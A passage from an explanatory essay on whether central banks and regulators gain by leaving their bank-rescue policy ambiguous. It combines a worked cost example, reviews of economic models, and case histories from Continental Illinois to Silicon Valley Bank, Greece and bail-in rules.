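The table assumes the authority will follow the odds. But when the firm fails, refusing a rescue costs 100 and granting one costs 40, as before, so an authority that tossed a coin and got "refuse" would still prefer to rescue the firm. Owners can work this out, so they treat p as 100% whatever the authority has said, and society's cost returns to 3.0. Randomizing requires the authority to refuse less often than a promise never to rescue would, but each refusal costs just as much.

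A patient authority gains slightly more from a reputation for rescuing firms only some of the time than from one for always refusing. If owners keep believing that the chance of rescue is 50%, the authority saves 1.6 a year (3.0 minus 1.4). Giving up 60 in a crisis to maintain that belief is therefore worthwhile at discount rates below about 2.7%, compared with 1.7% for always refusing.

A reputation for rescuing failing firms at random is much harder to check than a reputation for never rescuing them. An authority that promises never to rescue firms visibly breaks its word the first time it rescues one. If an authority is supposed to rescue half of failing firms, it has a 1 in 32 chance of rescuing five in a row while keeping to that policy, so outsiders could not be sure it had broken its word. Large firms fail too rarely for anyone to collect a long record.

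Eijffinger and Nijskens (2012) acknowledge in *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* that their result depends on commitment. In their model, a bank decides how much capital and cash to hold, and then depositors withdraw a random share of their money, with every share from none to all equally likely. A bank with 90 of deposits and 18 of cash can cover withdrawals of up to a fifth of its deposits, so it needs no help 20% of the time. With 36 of cash, it needs no help 40% of the time. If withdrawals exceed its cash, the bank must ask the authority for help, because there are no other lenders.

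In this model, the authority commits in advance to a probability of helping the bank but does not announce it. Never helping would cost too much to be believable, and always helping would make the bank careless. Because it might be refused help, the bank holds more capital and cash than the rules require, unless either is too expensive. The bank also has a reason to avoid failure because its capital is still useful in the second of the model's two periods.

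Eijffinger and Nijskens also find that the authority rescues the bank more often when the bank must pay a larger penalty for being rescued. They read this as a sign that ambiguity does not entirely cure forbearance, or going easy on failing banks. The worked example suggests a more favorable explanation, which is that a larger penalty reduces the need for uncertainty. If owners lost 10 in a rescue instead of 5, they would stay careful with a chance of rescue as high as 75%, and society's cost would fall to 1.1.

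Eijffinger and Nijskens justify the commitment by assuming an independent authority with a legal mandate and a sound reputation, and note that economists have made the same assumption about monetary policy since the 1980s. The comparison is weak, because large rescues are much rarer than interest rate decisions. Eijffinger and Nijskens also offer another interpretation, in which the bank does not fully know the authority's aims. If, for example, half of the officials who might be in charge would care enough about future risk-taking to refuse a rescue, the bank faces even odds, although no official decides at random. This answers the objection as long as some officials really would refuse and no crisis has yet revealed which kind is in charge.

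Other models use random closure without settling who enforces it. In a model by Shim (2011), summarised by Eijffinger and Nijskens, a regulator combines capital requirements and risk-based insurance fees with a chance of closing the bank. Goodhart and Huang (2005) also study many periods. According to Eijffinger and Nijskens, a bank's size justifies rescue in Goodhart and Huang's model only when moral hazard is the sole concern. If one failure can also spread to other banks, the number of banks in trouble becomes the main reason to intervene. The model leaves out bank managers' incentives, so it explains why an authority's rescues might look irregular but not whether this makes anyone careful.

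### Mixing without a promise

An authority that has made no commitment will randomize between rescuing and refusing only if both cost it the same. That can happen if the cost of a rescue depends on the firm's earlier behavior and the authority cannot see that behavior. In the worked example, suppose that rescuing a careful firm still costs 40, but that a risky firm wastes so much of the help that rescuing it costs 112. Refusing costs 100 either way.

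If owners were always careful, the authority would always rescue failing firms, and owners would then start taking risks. If all owners took risks, the authority would always refuse, and owners would become careful again. The only stable outcome is for owners to be careful half the time and for the authority to rescue half the failing firms. Risky firms fail five times as often as careful ones, so five in six failing firms took the risk, and a rescue costs (5 × 112 + 40) / 6 = 100 on average, the same as a refusal.

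The authority is now willing to rescue or refuse firms according to the odds, so this kind of uncertainty is sustainable. But it does little good, because owners have to be reckless fairly often or the authority would have no reason to refuse anyone. Society's expected cost is 5.5 a year, far above the 1.4 it could achieve with a commitment.

In Freixas's model, the lender of last resort always rescues a bank if its bankruptcy would cost society enough, which he takes as support for a "too big to fail" policy. These banks, whose caution matters most, would then face no uncertainty about rescue.

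### When the authority does not know either

Corrigan's remark about the cookbook suggests a better answer to the randomising objection. An authority may refuse a rescue, and mean it, because it does not yet know whether one is necessary. Nosal and Ordoñez's model, in which banks compete to avoid failing first, depends on this possibility.

Suppose a bank runs out of cash. If the trouble is confined to that bank, a healthy rival will take it over and society loses nothing. If every bank is in trouble, nobody can buy it, and its failure costs 100. A rescue costs 30 either way, because taxes distort the economy. The authority does better to wait if it thinks the chance of a general crisis is below 30%. At 20%, it expects to lose 20 by waiting and 30 by acting, so it doesn't rescue the bank, even though it never promised not to. When a second bank runs out of cash, the authority thinks a general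 crisis is more likely, and may rescue that one.

The authority also learns from waiting and can use what it learns in dealing with the remaining banks, so it may be willing to wait even when the chance of a general crisis is somewhat above 30%. In the basic version of the model, banks compete not to fail first until they borrow no more than they would if the authority could commit. When luck also affects which bank fails first, a slightly safer bank can no longer be sure of outlasting the others, and borrowing settles between the best level and the level without commitment.

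The effect is stronger when there are many banks, because the authority is more hopeful that a healthy buyer exists and the lesson from the first failure applies to more later decisions.

Banks can weaken the effect of this uncertainty by insuring each other. A bank hit by a purely local loss then receives payments from healthy banks and lasts longer than one hit by a general crisis. In the basic version of the model, the authority can tell from the timing of a failure which kind of trouble it faces, which removes the uncertainty that kept banks cautious. When the model includes luck, banks can insure each other up to a limit and remain cautious. Nosal and Ordoñez see this as a reason to regulate innovations such as securitisation, in which banks package their loans and sell them to investors, because insurance that makes each bank safer on its own can lead the whole system to take more risk.

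An authority's uncertainty about how far a failure would spread discourages a rescue only if the authority starts out fairly hopeful that the damage will be contained. At Continental Illinois, poor information made a rescue more likely. William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC at the time, later recalled that his staff, working from "sparse numbers", thought the collapse might threaten more than 2,000 banks.

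Santos and Suarez (2013), in *The Role of Liquidity Standards in Optimal Lending of Last Resort Policies*, show how not knowing whether a troubled bank is systemic affects an authority's decision to support it. The bank in their model is insolvent and worth more closed at once than kept open. Suppose it is worth 60 closed and 50 open, so that supporting it loses 10. If the bank is systemic, closing it also does 100 of damage to others. An authority that can't tell whether the bank is systemic will support it when the chance that it is exceeds 10%.

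| Chance that the bank is systemic | Chance of rescue if the authority cannot tell | Chance of rescue if it finds out in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

An authority that cannot tell whether a bank is systemic never rescues the bank with a 5% chance of being systemic and always rescues the one with a 20% chance, although that rescue is unnecessary four times in five. Santos and Suarez use the model to study liquidity standards, which make banks hold enough cash and similar assets to survive a run for a time. That time lets the authority find out how dangerous a failure would be. The authority then makes better decisions about both banks in the crisis, but only the bank that could previously count on a rescue becomes more careful, because the other now has a chance of rescue that it lacked before.

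In both models, banks are uncertain of rescue even though the authority does what seems best at the time, so it does not have to commit to following the result of a random draw. Banks would remain uncertain even if the authority published all it knows and its reasoning, because they would not know how the next crisis would look to it. The models therefore support the view that rescues are unpredictable better than they support a policy of keeping quiet about them.

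### When bankers and depositors guess differently

Most of these models treat ambiguity as a known probability of rescue. In practice, when the authority says nothing, people have to guess that probability, and after a change of law or a new kind of crisis they have no useful record to guess from. Vinogradov (2010), in *Destructive Effects of Constructive Ambiguity in Risky Times*, examines what happens when bankers and their depositors guess differently.

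In his model, depositors can hold a safe asset or put their money in a bank, and only banks can buy a risky asset that returns more on average. Deposits are uninsured. Suppose the safe asset returns 100, while the risky one has an 80% chance of returning 140 and otherwise returns nothing, for an average of 112. Suppose also that bankers lose almost nothing if the regulator closes their failed bank, but have to cover the whole shortfall if the regulator rescues it.

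If everyone expects closure, depositors want to be promised 125, because they will be paid only 80% of the time. Bankers can afford nearly 140, because they keep the gains and do not bear the losses. If everyone expects a rescue, depositors accept 100, and bankers can afford up to 112, allowing for what they would pay in a bad year. The two sides therefore agree in both cases.

If depositors expect closure and bankers expect a rescue, depositors want 125 and bankers will offer no more than 112, so the money stays in the safe asset. Both sides know the same facts about the economy, and either policy would have worked if the regulator had announced it.

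The problem arises only when investment is risky enough. If the asset paid 122.5 or 70, with the same average, depositors who expected closure would ask for only 107.5 and bankers could pay it. Vinogradov offers this as an explanation for the weak lending of 2009, when central banks supplied banks with large amounts of money but little of it reached businesses. Other explanations fit too, such as banks' losses and a shortage of sound borrowers. His model also leaves out moral hazard, so it includes a harm from vagueness but not the benefit that central bankers claim for it.

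Still, the result undermines the analogy with diplomacy, where two governments can sign the same text because they read it differently. If a banker and a depositor read a rescue policy differently, they may be unable to agree on any contract.

### Published rules and official discretion

Vinogradov's remedy is to tie rescues to public indicators of the state of the economy. Bankers and depositors would see the same figures, which neither could influence, and reach the same estimate of the chance of rescue. Some other economists recommend promising help in the worst case, which calms pessimists. Vinogradov's rule is meant to align the expectations of both pessimists and optimists.

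The value effect described by Cordella and Levy Yeyati is another reason to publish the rule. A promise of rescue in bad times can make owners protect their bank's future only if they know about it. An authority that secretly planned to rescue banks in every recession would pay for the same rescues but lose some or all of the extra caution.

A published rule can have the same effect as the coin toss. If half of all failures happen in recessions whatever the owners do, a promise to rescue firms only in recessions gives a 50% chance of rescue and a cost of 1.4 a year. A broken rule is easy to spot, unlike a rigged coin toss. Refusing a rescue may also be easier in good times, when healthy rivals can buy the failing firm and its failure does less damage.

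But owners may choose risks that go wrong only in recessions. In the worked example, if all the extra failures from the risky strategy came in recessions, they would cost the owners only 0.4 a year (8% of 5), less than the extra profit of 1. The owners would take the risk, and society's cost would rise to 3.6, more than if rescue were certain.

Discretion causes a different problem when officials know things that creditors do not. White and Walther study bail-ins, in which the authority covers a failing bank's losses by writing down or converting its creditors' claims. The remaining creditors may run if they take a tough bail-in as a sign that officials have seen something alarming. Officials with wide discretion therefore hold back to avoid sending that signal. White and Walther find that rules requiring a tough bail-in after bad public news would work better, because creditors would then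 learn nothing new from the action.

Corrigan's objection to a cookbook still applies to all such rules, since the next crisis may not match the chosen indicator. At the IMF, Enoch, Stella and Khamis (1997) took a middle position in *Transparency and Ambiguity in Central Bank Safety Net Operations*. They accepted that ambiguity may help against moral hazard and that some will remain in the handling of individual banks, but warned that it can also lead to excessive forbearance, since a supervisor that has never said when it would close a bank can always wait longer.

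Their main condition was that the authority be open about its help afterwards, so that others can judge whether the help was proper and the authority can preserve its reputation. Dong He, also at the IMF, went further, according to *Official lender-of-last-resort facilities prevent banking system failure*, a summary of his work. He argued that defined lending procedures, clear lines of authority and disclosure rules would reduce moral hazard and protect the lender from political pressure. An authority can follow both pieces of advice and still leave open whether it would save a particular bank, as long as it explains each decision afterwards.

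## What happened when rescue policy was left unclear

Before several bank crises, authorities had not said what they would do for a large bank's uninsured creditors. The creditors had to guess, so their behavior before and after the authorities acted is a test of whether uncertainty about rescue keeps banks careful.

### Continental Illinois, 1984

In the early 1980s the FDIC tried to make large depositors less sure of rescue. Its chairman, William Isaac, warned people with more than $100,000 in an account that they could no longer count on the agency, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How to Avoid Another Banking Crisis*. Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that had lent recklessly to oil and gas firms, failed in July 1982, and its large depositors lost money. In 1983 the FDIC began experimenting with "modified payoffs", which paid uninsured creditors only a share of their money, based on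 what it expected to recover from the failed bank's assets. It had used the method 13 times by the spring of 1984 and hoped to use it at banks of every size, according to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*.

But in 1980 the FDIC had also lent First Pennsylvania, a bank with $9 billion of assets, $325 million to stay open, and had protected all its creditors. Anyone lending to a big bank could therefore find evidence that they would be protected and evidence that they would take losses.

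Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest American bank. Its lending to businesses rose by 180% between 1976 and 1981, while Citibank's rose by 63%. Lenders and analysts mostly approved of this growth, and the rating agency Fitch still gave Continental its top grade in March 1982. But Continental had bought $1 billion of Penn Square's loans, and after Penn Square failed, Continental's lenders demanded much higher interest rates. The failure had shown them that the FDIC would let large depositors lose money, and also that Continental held bad loans, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from doubts about a rescue.

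In May 1984 rumours that Continental was about to fail set off a run. It lost about 30% of its funding in ten days, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, and only about 15% of its liabilities were insured deposits. On 17 May the FDIC guaranteed all the bank's creditors and joined a group of banks in lending it $2 billion. Creditors certain of a rescue would have had little reason to run, so some must have doubted it. Their doubt came years after the bank had made its bad loans, and it mainly sped up the crisis.

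The FDIC defended the guarantee by pointing to 66 smaller banks that had more than their equity deposited with Continental or lent to it, and another 113 that had at least half. Congressional staff replied that these figures ignored deposit insurance and whatever the banks would have recovered from Continental's assets. Isaac answered that the small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion and that some would have failed. In July the FDIC took an 80% stake and removed the top managers. Shareholders lost nearly everything. The rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion and ended the use of the modified payoff to discipline depositors.

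### The list of eleven banks

At congressional hearings on the rescue that September, Comptroller of the Currency C. T. Conover, who supervised Continental, admitted that "we don't have a way right now" to manage the failure of the largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that there was now a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail". *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by the R Street Institute, reported that the government would not at the time allow any of the 11 largest banks to fail. Conover had avoided naming the banks, and newspapers' lists of them differed slightly.

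O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, measured how bank shares moved in response, using an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return otherwise expected. Shares in the eleven banks on the *Journal*'s list rose by 1.3%, and shares in banks left off it fell. The effect varied with a bank's size and solvency. They also found that investors reacted to the policy the newspaper described rather than the one Conover had intended. Allen, Cyree and colleagues (2018), in *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail after the Dodd-Frank Act*, note that even listed banks that Conover's office did not supervise gained.

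A 1.3% rise is small. If a bank's shares are worth 4% of its assets, it equals about 5 cents for every $100 of assets. But an event study measures only the effect of new information, and investors had seen Continental rescued four months earlier, so share prices probably already reflected much of the benefit.

The effect on bonds was larger. *Too Big to Fail after All These Years* (Morgan and Stiroh, 2005) compared 162 bonds that banks issued in the nine quarters before the list appeared and the nine quarters after. The table adds figures from the same research, as reported in *Estimating the extent of the 'too big to fail' problem* (Siegert and Willison, 2015).

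| | Banks on the list | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in bond ratings after the list appeared | 1.1 notches | 2.2 notches |
| Extra yield for a rating one notch worse, before the list | 14.5 basis points | 14.5 basis points |
| Extra yield for a rating one notch worse, after the list | 15 basis points | 40 basis points |

After 1984, lenders charged other banks much more for extra risk than before, but charged the listed banks hardly any more. The ratings already allowed for government support, so the flatter relationship between ratings and yields at the listed banks means investors were even more confident of a rescue than the rating agencies were. The listed banks' average bond yields also fell by about 32 basis points relative to other banks', though this result falls just short of statistical significance.

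### Ambiguity as an official policy

Corrigan proposed constructive ambiguity partly to undo this. L. William Seidman, who followed Isaac at the FDIC, later wrote that regulators agreed to the policy but that "the markets knew" the largest banks would always be too big to fail.

Two failures soon after Corrigan's testimony of May 1990 suggest that the markets were right. That November, regulators closed Freedom National Bank, a small bank in Harlem, and depositors with more than the insurance limit, including several charities, at first got back only half of the excess. Two months later the Bank of New England failed with $21.9 billion of assets, and the FDIC protected every depositor. But Morgan and Stiroh point out that creditors of the bank's holding company were not repaid in full, although the FDIC had protected the equivalent creditors at Continental.

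Uninsured depositors at smaller banks faced a greater risk of loss. Between 1986 and 1991, the banks where the FDIC paid only insured depositors had average assets of about $65 million, compared with about $200 million where it arranged a sale or kept the bank open. According to the FDIC, uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19% of bank failures and rescues from 1986 to 1991, and in 62% from 1992 to 1994, after Congress had ordered the agency to choose the cheapest method. No very large bank failed in those last three years, so the 62% figure is weak evidence of how the FDIC would have treated one.

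### Northern Rock, 2007

In 1995 the Bank of England showed that it was willing to refuse a rescue when it let Barings, a merchant bank ruined by one trader's losses, fail without public money. On 12 September 2007, when banks were struggling to borrow from each other, its governor, Mervyn King, warned Parliament's Treasury Committee in a paper that lending to banks freely against weaker collateral would insure them after the event and encourage the next round of excessive risk-taking. But he left room for emergency loans, at a penalty rate, to a bank whose failure would seriously damage the economy.

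Officials had known for a month that Northern Rock might need a loan from the Bank of England. The mortgage lender raised most of its money in wholesale markets, which had closed to it in August. On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank for help, and the Bank confirmed the loan the next morning.

Savers queued outside Northern Rock's branches. Deposit insurance at the time paid the first £2,000 in full but only 90% of the next £33,000, so anyone with more than £2,000 in the bank could lose money. By Monday 17 September, savers had withdrawn about £4.6 billion, roughly a fifth of the bank's retail deposits. Northern Rock's shares fell by 31% on the Friday and 35% on the Monday. Doubt spread to another mortgage lender, Alliance & Leicester, whose shares fell by 31% on the Monday. That evening the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, guaranteed all existing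 deposits at Northern Rock. The queues soon ended, and Alliance & Leicester's shares won back most of their loss the next day.

The guarantee came five days after King's warning. Two days later, the Bank of England offered to lend other banks £10 billion for three months against mortgages, which was close to the general help King had argued against. In October the government began insuring the first £35,000 of each depositor's savings in full. It nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008 and paid the shareholders nothing. Britain had no legal procedure for winding down a large bank while keeping its services running, and Siegert and Willison trace the procedure it introduced in 2009 to this crisis.

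King's warning came too late to affect Northern Rock's choices, because the bank had built up its dependence on wholesale markets over several years. A central bank would expect other lenders, not the savers in the queues, to judge a mortgage lender's funding.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, like Continental, had a concentrated group of depositors with accounts far above the insurance limit, according to Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023). About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Under the law, these depositors could expect losses unless officials declared an exception, and officials had never done so for depositors of a bank that size outside a general crisis.

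Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked for $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank that morning. The FDIC first announced that uninsured depositors would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest, much like the modified payoff it had given up after Continental. On Sunday morning the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, said on television that the government would not bail out a bank's owners and investors as it had in 2008, but that it was concerned about depositors. By that evening officials had approved the systemic risk exception for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank in New York, which had lost about a fifth of its deposits on Friday.

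The exception covered only those two banks. On Monday, shares in First Republic, a California bank with similarly wealthy customers, fell by 62%. A fund that tracks regional bank shares fell by 12%, while shares in JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, fell by about 2%. The Federal Reserve's first estimates showed that deposits at banks outside the largest 25 fell by about $120 billion, or about 2%, in the week to 15 March, while deposits at the largest 25 rose by $67 billion.

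Yellen then tried to explain what would happen to everyone else:

- On 16 March Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma asked whether his state's community banks would get the same protection. She answered that uninsured depositors would be covered only if officials judged that a bank's failure threatened the whole system.
- On 21 March she told bankers that similar action could be justified if runs at smaller banks threatened to spread.
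- On 22 March she told senators that she had not considered or discussed insuring all deposits.
- On 23 March she told a House committee that the government was prepared to take further action if necessary.

First Republic's shares fell by 15% on 22 March. Yellen's remarks may have contributed, but the Federal Reserve also raised interest rates that afternoon, and investors were waiting for news of a private rescue. The bank lost about $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter, not counting the $30 billion that eleven large banks had deposited to support it. Regulators closed it on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan, which took over all the deposits, so officials did not need another exception.

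In March 2023, Senator James Lankford asked Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen whether all deposits at Oklahoma's community banks would be insured. In October 2024, the First National Bank of Lindsay, an Oklahoma bank with about $108 million of assets, failed. The FDIC initially gave its uninsured depositors half of their uninsured money, and any further payment depended on what the FDIC could recover.

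### What creditors learned

In all of these cases except the small banks, the authority decided within days to protect depositors. The protection was narrower than the phrase "too big to fail" suggests, because shareholders lost all or nearly all of their money at Continental, Northern Rock and Silicon Valley Bank, and bondholders lost money at the Bank of New England. After the first large failure, it was no longer unclear whether large banks' depositors would be rescued, but the threat of losses for owners mostly remained.

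Rescuing one bank also didn't assure depositors that the next would be rescued. They were still moving money to the largest banks after the rescue of 12 March 2023, and a small doubt about protection is enough to explain that. Suppose a company has $1 million at a regional bank, $750,000 of it uninsured. The company puts the chance of the bank failing in the next month at 2%, the chance that the authority would then refuse to protect uninsured deposits at 10%, and its loss in that case at 20% of the uninsured money. The expected loss is only $300, but moving the money costs almost nothing, so the company moves it. The same doubt would barely affect the interest rate on a long-term bond.

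Creditors seem to learn more from what authorities do than from what they say. Acharya and colleagues, whose work Siegert and Willison review, found that large financial firms' borrowing costs fell relative to smaller firms' after the government rescued Bear Stearns in March 2008, and rose after it let Lehman Brothers fail that September. Conover's testimony did move share prices, but it agreed with what the FDIC had just done at Continental, and investors are less easily persuaded by statements that contradict what authorities have done.

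Allen and colleagues tested this with the Dodd-Frank Act's rules to end emergency lending to individual firms. If investors had believed the rules, the largest banks' shares should have fallen, reversing the gains of 1984. Among the 55 banks studied, the largest hardly reacted. When an amendment limited emergency lending in July 2010, shares fell significantly at eleven banks, eight of them in the smallest group. The test is weaker than O'Hara and Shaw's because investors could see the law coming for months and other parts of it also affected profits. Allen and colleagues also cite Balasubramnian and Cyree, who found that the largest banks' advantage on one kind of debt shrank by 94% after the Act.

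If rescue is in doubt mostly for smaller banks, those banks have a reason to grow. Brewer and Jagtiani (2011), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, studied American mergers between 1991 and 2004, when official policy was ambiguous. They estimate that banks paid at least $15 billion extra for mergers that took them past the sizes commonly associated with protection.

### Where ambiguity may have worked

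These cases are biased against ambiguity because they include only banks that failed. They leave out any bank that survived because doubt about a rescue kept it careful. The best evidence for ambiguity may come from Conover's testimony, which abandoned it. Afterwards, lenders charged other banks much more for extra risk but barely raised the charge for banks on the list. An authority that keeps quiet at least avoids giving the largest banks that advantage.

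Refusals to rescue banks also seem to have had some effect. After Penn Square, Continental had to pay more for its funds and agreed with its supervisor to lend more cautiously, though by then it was too late. Morgan and Stiroh cite research by Flannery and Sorescu, who found that bank bond yields followed risk more closely in the late 1980s, as regulators began to impose losses on bondholders. For about fifteen years after the 1991 law, no large American bank failed on the scale of Continental. Yet Morgan and Stiroh found that between 1993 and 1998 lenders were still less sensitive to risk at the banks on the 1984 list, or their successors, than at others, so official silence had not restored lenders' doubt that these banks would be rescued.

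Fifteen years without a failure is weak evidence that ambiguity worked, because it would be only slightly less likely if ambiguity had failed. A firm with a 2% yearly chance of failure has a 74% chance of surviving that long. If confidence in a rescue raised its yearly chance of failure to 3%, roughly the proportional increase that Dam and Koetter found in Germany, it would still have a 63% chance.

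Share prices from before the 2008 crisis provide more direct evidence. Antill and Sarkar (2018), in *Is Size Everything?*, used them to estimate how much public support investors expected for very large financial firms. The estimate rose around the rescue of Continental, and its level before 2007 helped predict which firms received emergency loans from the Federal Reserve and the Treasury during the crisis. Investors had apparently guessed much of the policy that officials had declined to announce.

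## Measures that make a refusal to rescue credible

Investors could guess the officials' unstated policy because they could guess the losses a refusal would cause in a crisis. To make investors expect a refusal, an authority has to change those losses in advance. In the worked example, society loses 100 and the owners lose 20 after a refusal, compared with 40 and 5 after a rescue. The owners are careful only if they expect to lose at least 12.5. A commitment device changes one of these numbers or prevents the owners from choosing the risky strategy.

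| Device | What it changes | What the authority does in a crisis | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Rescues a risky firm | 10% × 40 − 1 = 3.0 |
| Ban or penalty on rescues | A rescue costs more than 100 | Refuses | 2% × 100 = 2.0 |
| Procedure that makes failure less harmful | A refusal costs 35 | Refuses | 2% × 35 = 0.7 |
| Harsh terms for owners | Rescued owners lose 20 | Rescues a careful firm | 2% × 40 = 0.8 |
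| Rule against the risky strategy | Owners cannot choose it | Rescues a careful firm | 2% × 40 = 0.8 |

The last column omits the cost of the device itself. A ban achieves the least, even when it holds, because society still bears the full 100 whenever a careful firm fails. Harsh terms and a rule against risk make a refusal unnecessary rather than believable, since the owners are careful even though they know a rescue would come.

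Chari and Kehoe's cap on debt and tax on size are meant to limit risk by rule. Such a rule works only if supervisors can recognise the risky strategy, but the banks that Duchin and Sosyura studied became riskier within categories that the capital rules treated alike.

### Legal limits on emergency lending

To be credible in the example, a ban on rescues has to add more than 60 to the cost of a rescue. Officials who broke it would need to fear a lawsuit, prosecution or political defeat bad enough to outweigh what society saves by the rescue.

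A weak ban can do harm. Suppose it only leads to delays and legal workarounds that raise the cost of a rescue from 40 to 90. Officials will still rescue the firm, its owners will still take the risk, and society's expected cost will rise from 3.0 to 8.0. Even a strong ban is the wrong policy for firms whose failure would cost more than 150.

The best-known American limit concerns the Federal Reserve. Since 1932, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act has allowed the Fed to lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed used this power in 2008 to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns and to lend up to $85 billion to AIG. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chair in 2008, testified in 2014 that "we very, very much did not want to make the loan" to AIG. *Ending Too Big to Fail* (Money and Banking, 2016) opens with this remark.

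The Dodd-Frank Act restricted the Fed's emergency lending under section 13(3) to programmes open to a broad group of borrowers. The Fed needs the Treasury Secretary's approval and adequate collateral, and it may not lend to insolvent firms. A 2015 Fed rule requires at least five firms to be eligible for each programme.

No firm like AIG has come close to failing since, so nobody knows whether the limits would hold in the case Congress had in mind. They have not prevented general rescues. In March 2020 the Fed opened programmes for money market funds, securities dealers and large companies. On 12 March 2023, the day officials protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, the Fed offered every American bank loans of up to a year against government bonds. It valued the bonds at face value, although rising interest rates had lowered many of their market prices.

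Banning help for a single firm while permitting help for many usefully removes the reward for being reckless alone, but it leaves the reward for failing alongside others. In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks take the same risks because the central bank can help only when most of them are in trouble, and the 2010 limits come close to writing that assumption into law.

Congress has also lifted its own bans in a crisis. In 2008 the Treasury used a fund meant for stabilising the dollar to guarantee money market funds, and Congress then forbade it to do so again. The Dodd-Frank Act required the FDIC to get Congress's approval before repeating its crisis guarantee of bank debt. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, suspended the ban on guaranteeing money market funds and gave the FDIC that approval, both until the end of the year. The Senate passed it by 96 votes to 0. A legislature's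 ban on an agency lasts only as long as the legislature wants it to, and in a crisis the legislature usually faces the same trade-off between 40 and 100 as everyone else.

Neel Kashkari ran the Treasury's bailout programme in 2008 and 2009 and now heads the Minneapolis Fed. According to a Hoover Institution article, he thinks officials would again rescue big banks and their creditors rather than "trigger many trillions of additional costs to society".

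A milder device is delegation, in which the legislature hands the decision to somebody who weighs the costs differently. Kenneth Rogoff proposed this for monetary policy in 1985, arguing for a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. An official deciding on rescues would have to dislike them enough to treat each one as costing at least 60 more than it does, which is a lot to ask of anyone who will have to explain the damage from refusing. Requiring several bodies to agree, as the 1991 law on failing banks does, helps only if such a person is in charge of one of them, and in March 2023 none of them refused.

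### Article 125 and Greece

European governments put a ban on rescuing each other into the treaty that created the euro. Under what is now Article 125 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, neither the Union nor any member state may be liable for, or assume, the commitments of another member state. The treaty can be changed only if every member ratifies the change, so the ban is much harder to repeal than an American statute. The ban was meant to stop a government from borrowing too much in the expectation that its neighbours would pay.

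Lenders apparently gave the European Union's no-bailout rule little weight. In the mid-2000s Greece paid only about a quarter of a percentage point more than Germany to borrow for ten years. Lenders may also have misjudged Greek finances, because the official figures made them look better than they were. Late in 2009 a new Greek government announced a far larger deficit than its predecessor had reported, and investors began to demand much higher rates. In May 2010 the other euro states and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend Greece €110 billion.

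The governments argued that they had not assumed any Greek debt, because Greece still owed its creditors the full amount and now owed its neighbours too. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this kind of argument in 2012, when Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, challenged the euro area's permanent rescue fund. The court held that Article 125 permits help as long as the state remains responsible to its creditors and the conditions attached to the help push it towards sound budgets.

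Article 125 therefore did not raise the cost of a rescue above the cost of refusing one. It did affect the form of the rescue, since governments that could not simply pay Greek debts made loans with harsh conditions instead. For a Greek government deciding how much to borrow, the prospect of those conditions resembles raising the owners' loss in a rescue from 5 towards 20.

Lenders whose Greek government bonds fell due in 2010 and 2011 were repaid in full, largely out of the official loans, so a bank that had lent to Greece for three years in 2007 lost nothing by ignoring the EU treaty's no-bailout clause. Those still holding bonds in March 2012 had to accept new ones with less than half the face value. The IMF conceded in 2013 that the delay in restructuring had given private creditors time to reduce their exposure.

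### Resolution plans and bail-in debt

Resolution procedures like the one in the Dodd-Frank Act aim to reduce the 100 that a refusal costs. Much of that damage comes from ordinary bankruptcy, which freezes payments, ends contracts and forces asset sales. If the firm's services kept running while its owners and some of its creditors took the losses, the damage might fall below 40, the cost of a rescue, and the authority would no longer want to rescue the firm.

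Bail-in is the main tool. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 80 of deposits, 12 of bonds that the authority may convert into shares, and 8 of equity. It then loses 10.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bail-in bonds | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | −2 | 10 |

Over a weekend the authority cancels the old shares and converts the bonds into new shares. On Monday the bank opens with equity of 10 against assets of 90, more equity than it had before the loss. The old shareholders have lost 8 and taxpayers have paid nothing. The bondholders have lost 2, assuming that the new shares are worth what the accounts suggest.

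Imposing a failing bank's losses on its creditors requires enough debt that can be converted into equity. Under a standard that the Financial Stability Board agreed in 2015, the largest global banks have had to fund themselves with equity and such debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets since 2022. These banks also write resolution plans, which show how the authorities could keep vital services going and separate or sell the rest. In April 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks as not credible.

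A resolution regime changes behaviour only if it makes a refusal cost less than a rescue. If bail-in cuts the cost of a refusal from 100 to 60, the authority will still prefer a rescue that costs 40. Owners who know this will take the risk, and society's expected cost will stay at 3.0, plus the cost of preparing the plans.

Bail-in may not be enough to make a refusal to rescue credible, for several reasons. If other banks or pension funds own the bail-in bonds, the loss moves to them. Creditors may run if they read the bail-in as bad news, which is why officials in White and Walther's model hold back from imposing one. A bank whose bonds have been converted into equity may be solvent but still short of cash. If a bank has foreign subsidiaries, foreign officials must trust the procedure enough not to intervene. In 2017, when some in Washington wanted to rely on the bankruptcy code alone, Andrew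 Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, called the prospect "worrying", as Money and Banking reported.

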